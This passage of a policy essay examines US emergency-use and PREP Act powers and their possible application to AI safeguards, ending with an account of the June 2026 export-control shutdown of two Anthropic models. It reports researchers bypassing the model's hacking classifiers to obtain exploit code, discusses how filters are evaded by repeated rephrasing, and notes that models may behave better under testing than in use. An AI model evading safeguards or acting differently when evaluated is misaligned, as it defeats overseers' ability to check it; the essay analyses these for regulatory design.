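Section 564 allows an EUA declaration to end either because the threat has ceased to exist or because the product's approval status has changed so that it no longer needs an EUA. The second ground could work almost automatically if each declaration covered one product. But HHS wrote the COVID-19 declarations for whole classes of products, and Becerra reasoned that the second ground did not apply while some products in each class remained unapproved. That left only the first ground, a judgment about the threat. Because a virus that keeps circulating will nearly always have some potential to cause another emergency, the declarations would in practice last as long as a secretary wanted them to.

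### What the 2026 decision did to immunity

On June 29, 2026, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. determined that the circumstances justifying the COVID-19 EUAs no longer existed. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reported that reliance on emergency products had declined and that HHS was encouraging manufacturers and health workers to move to fully approved ones. The declarations supporting the FDA authorizations for tests, respirators and other devices end after 180 days. The Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lists a later end date for medicines.

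The June decision did not end the immunity from lawsuits. It ended declarations made under section 564, whereas the immunity comes from a separate PREP Act declaration that HHS had already extended to December 31, 2029. The FDA describes the PREP Act declaration as "distinct from, and not dependent on" the EUA declarations, on the same page that links to the 2026 termination notices. To shorten the immunity, HHS would have to amend the PREP Act declaration. News reports disagreed about whether the immunity had ended, and *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (Kyrylenko, 2026) had the main point right.

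But some products will lose immunity indirectly. A drug, vaccine or device must have a recognized legal status to be a covered countermeasure, and some COVID-19 products have only an EUA. Once the declaration supporting that EUA ends, new uses of the product will generally fall outside the PREP Act. Earlier uses stay protected, and the protection presumably also covers treatment that a patient had already started and that section 564 allows to continue. Pfizer's vaccine has full approval, so it does not need an EUA to qualify.

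Approved drugs may have less legal protection than approved vaccines. According to HHS, the 2023 amendment extended immunity for ordinary commercial supply to products with an EUA, licensed COVID-19 vaccines, and approved tests and other devices. It did not mention approved drugs. A drug that moves from an EUA to full approval might therefore need another basis for immunity, such as a federal contract.

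HHS now holds that COVID-19 poses a credible risk of a future emergency, which justifies PREP Act immunity until 2029. It also holds that the circumstances justifying EUAs have ended. These positions are in tension but do not strictly contradict each other. An EUA finding requires a potential effect on national security or on US citizens abroad, while the PREP Act requires only a threat to health. Secretaries from different administrations also made the findings, eighteen months apart.

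### Declarations made before an emergency

Neither "significant potential" nor "credible risk" has a numerical threshold, and HHS has used both phrases for very different situations. In April 2013, a bird flu virus called H7N9 was infecting people in China. On April 19, the health secretary found a significant potential for an emergency, and the FDA authorized a CDC test for the virus three days later. The secretary made the same finding on May 29 for MERS, a coronavirus disease then found mainly in the Middle East, and the FDA authorized a test on June 5. In July 2024, the secretary widened the H7N9 finding to cover any influenza A virus with pandemic potential, including viruses that had not yet emerged.

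In August 2025 the agency also made an EUA declaration for drugs against New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae feed on the flesh of living animals.

HHS issued a PREP Act declaration for smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, in October 2008. When the related disease mpox spread in 2022, liability immunity was already available, and HHS amended the declaration mainly to emphasize that it applied to the mpox virus and to let more people give the vaccines. The secretary made the EUA determination for mpox and the EUA declaration for vaccines on August 9, 2022, and the FDA issued its first mpox vaccine EUA the same day.

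A much narrower example came in May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship. Rodents carry the virus in South America, but it can also spread between people. The World Health Organization had reported eight cases and three deaths, and the United States had brought home 18 passengers. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) found a credible risk of a future emergency, although the rodents that carry the virus have not been found in the country. It granted immunity for one experimental drug, favipiravir, and only for voluntary use under the FDA's rules for research. It recommended the drug only for people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts. Immunity ran until July 18, with one more month for winding down. The PREP Act operated here without an EUA.

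At the other extreme, the military route can cover a danger that never goes away entirely. On July 15, 2026, the Secretary of War found an actual or potential emergency involving a heightened risk of attack on US forces. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) then allowed emergency authorization of drugs for severe pain, including pain from gunshot and blast injuries. The law gives the health secretary 45 days after the finding to decide, but the declaration came after 47, so the secretary either decided in time and signed slightly later or missed the deadline. Section 564 sets no penalty for missing it.

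### How far courts can intervene

The two statutes limit judicial review in different ways. The PREP Act bars federal and state courts from reviewing any action the secretary takes under its subsection on declarations, "whether by mandamus or otherwise." Mandamus is a court order that makes an official carry out a duty, so a company denied immunity cannot ask a judge to compel a declaration either. The clause has no exception for constitutional claims, but it is less certain that courts would enforce it against them.

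Actions that the secretaries of health, defense and homeland security take under Section 564 are "committed to agency discretion." US courts generally take this phrase to mean that they cannot review whether a decision was reasonable, although they may still hear a claim that it was unconstitutional. This bar on review is weaker than the PREP Act's but covers more decisions: the threat finding, the declaration, each EUA and each revocation. Under the PREP Act, courts still decide who and what the immunity covers, as they did in *Maglioli* and *Waters*.

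The best argument for limiting judicial review applies only to immunity. A manufacturer must decide whether to supply a product long before anyone sues over it. If a judge could rule three years later that the risk had never been credible, the manufacturer could not rely on the declaration, and its insurer would have to include that possibility in its premiums. Immunity that a court might later void would have done little to reassure the insurers who withdrew in 1976.

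For EUAs, the argument rests more on speed and uncertainty. An official acting on a potential emergency must decide before the evidence is in, and a court would find it hard to judge the official's forecast because a successful response might keep it from coming true. A mistaken declaration also does little harm, because it only lets the FDA consider products. The FDA must still review each product, and nobody has to make or use it.

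This last point would not carry over to AI orders. A declaration that let officials withdraw a model could cause immediate losses to a named company and its customers. If legislators copied the review clauses with the rest of the medical model, they would remove the main protection against error or abuse where it is most needed. Even a PREP Act declaration harms some people, since it takes away injured people's right to sue.

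### Permanent emergencies and lost trust

EUA declarations tend to last for years. The FDA still lists EUAs for Ebola tests under a declaration from August 2014, even though it allowed another Ebola test onto the market through an ordinary route in 2019. A military determination from June 2018 supported an EUA for a new freeze-dried plasma product in August 2024.

Walsh and Blandon, in *When Will the Emergency End?*, a post on a food and drug law blog, argue that this is "not a bad thing" because the declarations keep useful products available. That is a reasonable defense of each product, since few people would benefit if a working Ebola test disappeared because no one had recently caught Ebola in the United States. It is a weaker defense of the declaration, because a test that hospitals still need after twelve years should have gone through ordinary approval by then, if its maker had enough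 reason to apply.

Ending a declaration also does less harm than this argument implies, because restarting one is quick. The FDA issued the EUA for the H7N9 test within three days of the finding. If a dangerous coronavirus variant appeared in 2028, the secretary could make a new declaration in a day, and the FDA would already have extensive files on the earlier products. The companies would still need new EUAs and working factories, which might take longer.

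Whether long declarations reduce public trust is harder to establish. The reaction to the Andes virus declaration gives some evidence, but mainly about committed critics. The New American's *Kennedy’s Hantavirus PREP Act Declaration Reopens Emergency Powers Debate* describes accusations that Kennedy, who had attacked the emergency powers used during COVID-19, was violating the Constitution himself. Nicolas Hulscher of the McCullough Foundation first warned about an experimental Army vaccine, then acknowledged that the declaration covered only favipiravir, and only for two months. He still called for Congress to repeal the PREP Act, so the declaration's narrow scope evidently did not overcome his objection to the power itself. The magazine campaigns against the Act and chose whom to quote, so its account is weak evidence about the wider public.

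### Four ways to limit a declaration

An **automatic expiry date** forces a decision about renewal, but it matters who makes it. The general COVID-19 emergency lasted 90 days at a time, and the secretary renewed it 13 times. The PREP Act declaration was due to expire at the end of December 2024, and HHS published the five-year extension on December 11. In both cases, the official whose power was about to expire could extend it alone. Expiry seems to work better when the period fits the threat. Andes virus symptoms can take six weeks to appear, so immunity until mid-July covered the time the returning passengers might take to fall ill and get treatment, plus a few weeks for their contacts. No similar fact about COVID-19 explains why its declaration should last until 2029.

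**Renewal by Congress** would give someone other than the official who declared the emergency a say in whether it continues. Neither statute requires it, though the PREP Act does require a report to Congress. A vote every 90 days would be unrealistic for a body that passed 27 laws in 2023. One vote after a year is more plausible, but for COVID-19 it would have fallen in early 2021, when every COVID-19 vaccine in use in the United States depended on an EUA. A deadlock over an unrelated issue could then have stopped the vaccination campaign. If the law let the declaration continue when Congress failed to vote, the requirement would achieve little. A workable compromise might be to begin a wind-down of several months if Congress missed the vote, during which it could still act.

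**Published reasons** take little effort to produce, and HHS has sometimes given informative ones. In its 2023 EUA notice, it discussed particular variants and treatments. In its 2024 immunity notice, it cited continuing illness and the need to keep developing and stockpiling products, but it also relied on the convenience of pharmacies, noting that nearly 90% of Americans lived within five miles of one. Convenience is a good reason to let pharmacists give vaccines permanently, but it does little to show that there is an emergency. HHS did not explain why immunity should last five years rather than one or two, and because no court can review the declaration, nobody could make it give a better answer. Still, the published text made it easier for outsiders to see that an emergency law was now supporting an ordinary pharmacy service.

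A **wind-down period** lets officials end an emergency without stranding the people using the products, which removes one of the strongest excuses for keeping it going. Section 564 requires enough advance notice for companies to recover or dispose of unapproved products, and for others to deal with labels and information that no longer apply. Governors also got 90 days' notice before the general emergency ended, according to HHS's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* page. PREP Act declarations must continue coverage for some time after their end date. Products that the government obtained for the national stockpile while a declaration was in force remain covered until someone uses them, so immunity for some stockpiled COVID-19 products could outlast 2029.

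Waiting would be dangerous if a product turned out to be harmful. Section 564 avoids this by requiring advance notice only when the whole declaration ends. The FDA can revoke a single EUA without that notice, and can do so while the declaration stands, as it did with hydroxychloroquine in 2020 and later with the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). An AI law would also need separate rules for ending the emergency and withdrawing a single measure. Businesses that had built their services on an emergency safeguard might reasonably need six months to replace it, but a safeguard that was leaking users' data would have to be withdrawn at once.

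## What could an emergency permission do for AI, which mostly needs no licence?

An emergency permission for AI would do little under current law, because a US company can generally release a new model, or a new filter for an existing one, without government permission. It could still help where another law blocks a safeguard, or in fields such as medicine where AI products already need approval. It would matter far more if Congress required approval for advanced models, as a Senate bill introduced in December 2026 proposes.

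### What the ban contributes

The ban on unapproved products gives the FDA its leverage. Pfizer accepted the more than twenty conditions in its authorization letter because it could not lawfully sell a dose otherwise. A company that received an emergency permission for an AI filter it was already free to use could ignore any condition it disliked, and it could keep using the filter even if officials revoked the permission.

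The ban also produces much of the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. Firms test the way the regulator wants because they cannot sell otherwise, and the experiments cost them far more than the decision itself. A drug company also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since its newest products earn the most and it will soon need approval for another. An office that authorized AI safeguards in an emergency would have neither this routine testing nor these repeated dealings with firms to rely on.

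Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation is suited to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) yet. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took it. But a developer or customer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, and either step can change its risks. It is unclear which changes create a new product, or how far a test of one version applies to the next. A model can also be dangerous before release because thieves could copy it, whereas a failed drug mostly goes unused.

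AI's risks are also harder to measure than a drug's. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have good statistics on it. AI testers rely heavily on red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and they tend to test for dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better during a test than in use. Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing once a product is on sale. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies it had requested five years later.

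These obstacles don't prove that approval cannot work, and some have shrunk since 2024. For instance, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. In drug regulation, Congress let federal officials inspect and remove drugs already on the market in 1906, but did not require review before sale until the 1930s. If AI law develops in the same order, officials will be able to withdraw models well before developers need approval to release them, and until then an emergency permission will have no approval requirement to relax.

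### Voluntary review in 2026

The federal government has moved towards reviewing models without formally banning unreviewed ones. Roll Call reported that an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The order disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. But when Anthropic widened access to two of its models that month, the administration used export controls to restrict them.

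In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse Than an “FDA For AI”*, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise." Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, he complains that companies do not know what makes a model too dangerous to release, what would make it safe enough, or what officials might do to a company that declines the tests. He also opposes FDA-style approval, but thinks a formal system would at least have published reasons, technical criteria, a way to appeal and limits set by Congress.

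The complaint about unclear standards is convincing. The comparison with the FDA is less so, partly because Londoño also accuses the FDA of adding reviews for political reasons. Another reason is that the safeguards he values belong to ordinary approval, whereas Section 564 leaves emergency decisions to officials' discretion, with very little court review. An AI permission copied from it would bring back much of what he objects to.

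An informal ban could also slow down a safeguard. Suppose a developer has just retrained a model to fix a dangerous flaw, but believes that officials will punish it for releasing the model without clearance. It may wait for approval that no law requires and that officials have no deadline to give. A written permission would tell the developer that it could go ahead, but so would a clear statement that fixes need no clearance.

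Groups that want much more regulation than Londoño does share his view that Congress should replace the present arrangement with a statute. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. The signers included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

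### Laws that can delay a safeguard

A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually add a filter or restore an earlier version without legal difficulty. Laws can create problems when a safeguard has to reach someone else's computer, read other people's messages, or change a product that a regulator has already reviewed. There is no well-known case of these laws delaying an AI safeguard in an emergency, so the argument for waivers rests on the wording of the statutes and on experience in related fields.

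The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and obtain information from it. The Act also makes it a crime to deliberately cause damage by sending code, and damage includes making a program or data unavailable. If copies of a dangerous model were running on thousands of other people's servers, its developer could not legally break in to delete or patch them. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which can include correcting a flaw, but that policy does not stop a server's owner from suing.

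The government already has a way to do this. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left hidden programs, called web shells, on victims' servers. Microsoft published fixes on March 2, but hundreds of machines in the United States still had web shells weeks later. In April, a federal court in Houston gave the FBI a warrant to delete them remotely. The FBI sent each web shell a command to erase itself, but it did not patch the flaws or look for other malicious software.

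An emergency waiver would let a private company do the same without a warrant. This would be much more dangerous than an EUA, because the owner of a server could not refuse a stranger's patch the way a patient can refuse an unapproved vaccine, and a bad patch could make a hospital's records unavailable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorized companies to defend their own networks, and other people's with consent, but excluded measures that gain unauthorized access to outside systems or substantially harm them. A faster warrant process, with the developer supplying technical help, would probably achieve most of what a waiver could.

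Monitoring is a better candidate. The federal Wiretap Act bars intercepting the contents of electronic communications but allows it if one party consents. An AI company that scans its own users' chats is fairly safe, since it is arguably a party to them and can obtain consent through its terms of service. An outside safety firm faces more legal risk, especially in states such as California that generally require everyone's consent. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), callers to Verizon and other companies alleged that Google's AI customer-service software had monitored their calls. A federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google was allegedly able to use the calls to improve its own models.

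A temporary waiver could protect an outside monitor from this kind of claim, provided it barred the monitor from using the chats for anything else. But in many cases, clear notice to users would give the same protection without an emergency law.

US law already has an emergency exception for sharing what a monitor finds. The Stored Communications Act generally prevents companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents. But a company may disclose the contents to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. No official has to declare an emergency first. The exception does not let one AI company send users' chats to another, and courts have not settled how the Act applies to chatbots.

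Congress could fill part of that gap permanently. In July 2026, four lawmakers introduced a bill to let AI developers and security researchers share more information about threats, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). One of its targets is distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. A permission alone would not remove the risk of antitrust claims and other lawsuits, so companies may still hesitate to share information.

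Of these obstacles, only prior review closely resembles the rule an EUA lifts. The maker of an AI medical device must usually go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A filter that suppressed some of a diagnostic program's results could easily be such a change. The agency generally does not require advance review of updates made only to fix security holes, so many urgent patches can be released without it.

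An EUA would be the obvious solution for other changes to medical AI, but section 564 does not cover every emergency. If a widely used diagnostic program suddenly began to miss cancers, hospitals would badly need a corrected version. But a software error is not a biological agent, so the health secretary could not use it to justify an EUA unless Congress added another trigger to section 564.

### AI products that the FDA has authorized

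The FDA issued EUAs for several AI products during COVID-19 because the pandemic met the legal trigger and the products counted as medical devices. In May 2020, it authorized CLEWICU, a program that used intensive-care data to predict which patients were likely to deteriorate. The agency later cleared a version of the software through its ordinary process.

In March 2021, the FDA authorized a more unusual product, the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor. The armband measured a person's pulse with light sensors for a few minutes, and a machine-learning model then looked for signs associated with infection, such as abnormal clotting. The device was meant for people without symptoms who had already passed a temperature check, and it could not diagnose COVID-19. In a hospital study of 467 people, it flagged 98.6% of those who had the virus and cleared 94.5% of those who did not.

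Even with those figures, most of the armband's warnings would be wrong if few of the people screened were infected. At an infection rate of 1%, it would flag about 99 infected people and 550 healthy ones out of every 10,000, so only about 15% of its warnings would be correct. That could still be useful at the door of a school, where the next step was a proper test, but it would be a poor basis for anything more drastic. The armband shows that the FDA can apply its emergency criteria to machine learning, but the value of the authorization depended on what people did with a warning.

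The FDA also has a way to settle some changes years ahead. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. One example the FDA has used is software that watches the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. A plan for such software would have three parts:

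- A description of the modifications. The manufacturer might want to retrain the software on new patient data to reduce false alarms.
- A protocol for making and testing them. It would specify the data, the tests and the pass mark, such as fewer false alarms with no fall in the share of real crises detected. It would also explain how hospitals would receive the update.
- An assessment of the impact. Retraining on data from a few hospitals might make the alarm less reliable elsewhere, for instance, so the manufacturer would have to explain how it would detect and limit that risk.

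The manufacturer can install the retrained software if it passes. The plan does not cover a new claim that the software can predict a crisis before it begins, so the FDA must review that change.

This partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's question about when a changed model becomes a new product, because the regulator and the company decide this in advance for particular changes. An AI developer and a regulator could similarly agree that the developer may tighten a filter, shorten users' sessions or switch off a tool, provided the new version passes certain tests. But a plan can only cover changes that someone has thought of. If attackers discovered a new way to manipulate a model, the developer might need a fix that no plan described.

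### What "may be effective" would mean for a filter

Suppose attackers are using a chatbot to plan break-ins at water utilities, and its developer has written a filter to block them. An official applying the EUA criteria would ask whether the filter may work, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether there is a better alternative.

Evidence on the first question could arrive much faster than for a vaccine. Engineers could replay recorded attacks against the filter within hours and ask red teamers to find ways around it. They could also run it in "shadow mode," where it flags suspicious requests in real traffic without blocking them, and then turn on blocking for a small share of users.

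The results would still be only a stand-in for what officials care about. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA approves many drugs on surrogate endpoints, such as the size of a tumor, because waiting to see who survives would take too long. The share of test attacks that a filter blocks is a surrogate for the number of break-ins it prevents, and not a very reliable one, because attackers can keep rephrasing their requests. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A reasonable reading of "may be effective" would therefore require tests against people who can adapt, not just a high score on old attacks, and some way to detect repeated attempts.

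False alarms would be the most obvious risk. If a service received ten million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, a filter as accurate as the Tiger Tech armband would catch about 99 of the attacks and block roughly 550,000 harmless requests. Security staff at the utilities might be affected most, because their questions resemble the attackers'. This problem has already arisen to some extent. According to Londoño, when Anthropic restored public access to Claude Fable after the June restrictions, new guardrails limited the model's capabilities and passed users to weaker models more often.

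A monitor has further risks. It may need to read private conversations, and one that could shut systems down would attract hackers. A safeguard can also do harm by reassuring people. If officials believe a mediocre filter works, they may leave running a dangerous model that they would otherwise have restricted.

The third criterion would need rewriting. Only an *approved* alternative can rule out an EUA. Where nothing needs approval, no approved alternative exists, so every filter would meet the criterion. An AI version would have to require comparing the filter with other measures, including limiting access and rolling back the model. A rollback will sometimes be better, because people have used the earlier version for months and know more about how it fails.

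### How the MONITOR Act would create a ban

In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, goes further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its release. Independent organizations, not the government, would test the models.

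Similar ideas have come up in Congress before. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced models to complete a federal safety evaluation before commercial use, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A year later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a power to stop dangerous releases.

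If officials can only block a release, a model is lawful until they act, so an emergency permission could only reverse their own orders. It would do more if the law required approval before release, because a delay by the regulator would then keep useful models off the market along with dangerous ones, which is the problem that EUAs exist to solve.

Suppose a law like the MONITOR Act is in force and the chatbot in the water-utility example has been approved. The filter does not fully work, so the developer retrains the model overnight to refuse the attackers' requests. If the law treats the retrained model as a new one, releasing it before a full review would be illegal. The developer could keep selling the approved but flawed version or close the service to everyone.

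An emergency permission would add a third option. The regulator could look at the first test results and allow the retrained model for, say, 60 days while the independent verifiers finished their review. It could require the developer to withdraw the old version, report failures daily and tell business customers what had changed. If the developer broke these conditions, the regulator could enforce them by revoking the permission, which would make it illegal again to release the retrained model.

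A licensing law without such an exception could repeat the testing failure of February 2020, when the FDA enforced its approval rule and left the country dependent on one faulty test. The simplest protection would be to exempt narrow safeguards, such as filters that leave the model unchanged, from approval. Change control plans could cover foreseeable retraining, with emergency permissions reserved for unplanned fixes.

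Developers would also be tempted to use the exception for new products. A company could sincerely describe a more capable model as a defensive tool because it might find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, but the same model might also be better at breaking into systems. An emergency permission for such a model would need tighter limits than one for a patch. It might start by allowing access only for a few trusted organizations, an approach the government used in June 2026.

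The reach of a licensing law would depend on how it defined a covered developer. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June, defines "frontier developer" to include only companies with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If a licensing law used the same threshold, a small firm that modified a freely available model would need no approval, and the regulator would have no permission to revoke if the modified model proved dangerous. The MONITOR Act's sponsors still have time to settle such details because they will have to reintroduce the bill after the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

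## What happened when the US government restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Some US organizations got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30.

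The June 2026 restrictions are the closest the United States has come to an emergency withdrawal of an AI model. Officials had no law for this purpose, so they used an export law.

### From launch to shutdown

The two models, which Anthropic released on June 9, are the same system with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so only selected partners could use it for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests related to hacking. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government knew about the launch beforehand and did not object.

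Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on Thursday, June 11. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought it up during a call about something else. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

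Events moved quickly on Friday, June 12 (all times are Eastern):

- In the morning, the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary and other senior officials met to discuss the model.
- At about 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow and the safeguards were sound.
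- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice," it would need a license to give any foreign national access to either model, on pain of criminal and civil penalties.
- By about 10 p.m., both models were offline.

The 90-minute deadline was therefore part of an informal demand. The letter gave no time at all, because it took effect immediately.

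Talks began that weekend, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. On June 26, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Fable 5 stayed offline until July 1, the day after Commerce lifted all controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

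### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which Commerce sends to tell one company that it needs an export license for a named item. Such letters take effect without public notice or comment. The department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

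According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two sources of authority. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the military-intelligence rule in the department's export regulations. It lets officials require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

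Lawyers doubted that either provision reached this far. Export law covers "technology," which it defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, probably qualify, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back.

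It is also doubtful that such an exchange is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked this power. That is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

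Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a foreign company could copy a model through its answers (distillation), so access might eventually give away the technology itself. The essay rejects this by analogy with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the regulations still do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The analogy is good but not perfect, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

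The government could also argue that the model's individual answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the definition arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work before it could justify blocking every answer to every foreigner.

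Even if access counts as an export, the order was far broader than the military-intelligence rule. The rule covers particular users in particular countries, while the order's license requirement applied equally to a Canadian programmer, a British government laboratory and a Chinese spy agency.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before the letter was public. Later that week, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said it was on "very shaky legal ground." Bullock's view probably deserves more weight, because by then lawyers could see which provisions Lutnick had relied on.

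### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

No court decided any of these questions. The only reported challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It relied on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to strike down the order. The company said the order was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allowed.

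Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit. It had already sued the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon, but this time it was negotiating to restore access to its models and had good reason not to antagonize the officials who would decide.

The government can therefore still rely on the legal theory. In November 2026, Commerce issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, but the rule does not cover models.

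### How an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether. Export law gave them no direct way to order that, because it regulates what goes to foreigners. But it treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to everyone who was not a citizen or permanent resident, including some Anthropic employees.

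To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every user immediately. Even a good identity check at login would have missed many users. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, many requests reach a model through other companies' software or automated agents, so the developer may not know who is behind them.

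The order restricted who could use Fable 5, although the reported danger was what the model would do. The officials got the worldwide withdrawal they wanted only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and so had no other way to comply. If it had been able to, Fable 5 would have stayed online for Americans with the weakness unrepaired, and an American criminal could have kept using it.

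The export rules also hindered repairs. Read literally, the order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models that the government wanted fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, lost access too. The June 26 letter partly solved this problem by exempting foreign employees of Anthropic and the trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government could approve a list of known organizations to use it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

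The shutdown was less disruptive than it might have been because Anthropic's older models stayed online. Customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, so in practice the order worked as a rollback. A company that had only one model, or whose older models had the same flaw, would have had no replacement to offer.

### Comparison with an emergency use authorization

| | EUA | June 2026 restrictions |
|---|---|---|
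| Criteria | In the statute, with detailed public guidance | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, with no published test for AI models |
| Reasons | FDA's letter summarizes its conclusions | Lutnick's letter named the risk but not the evidence |
| Conditions | Listed in the letter | None for keeping the models online, then commitments agreed in private |
| Partial access | Possible from the first day | After two weeks, for Mythos 5 only |
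| Review | FDA must review each EUA periodically | No fixed review date |
| Exit | Stated grounds for revision or revocation | "Until further notice" |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because Commerce was taking a product off the market, which is closer to revoking an EUA than to issuing one. The FDA revoked its EUA for hydroxychloroquine eleven weeks after issuing it, but officials who believe attackers can already misuse a model cannot wait that long.

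But officials could have supplied most of what was missing in June within hours rather than weeks. They had Amazon's findings by Friday morning. Lutnick could have summarized them in the letter and told Anthropic what it had to fix to get the order lifted. He could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and the existing Mythos partners on the first day, since the company had a list of them.

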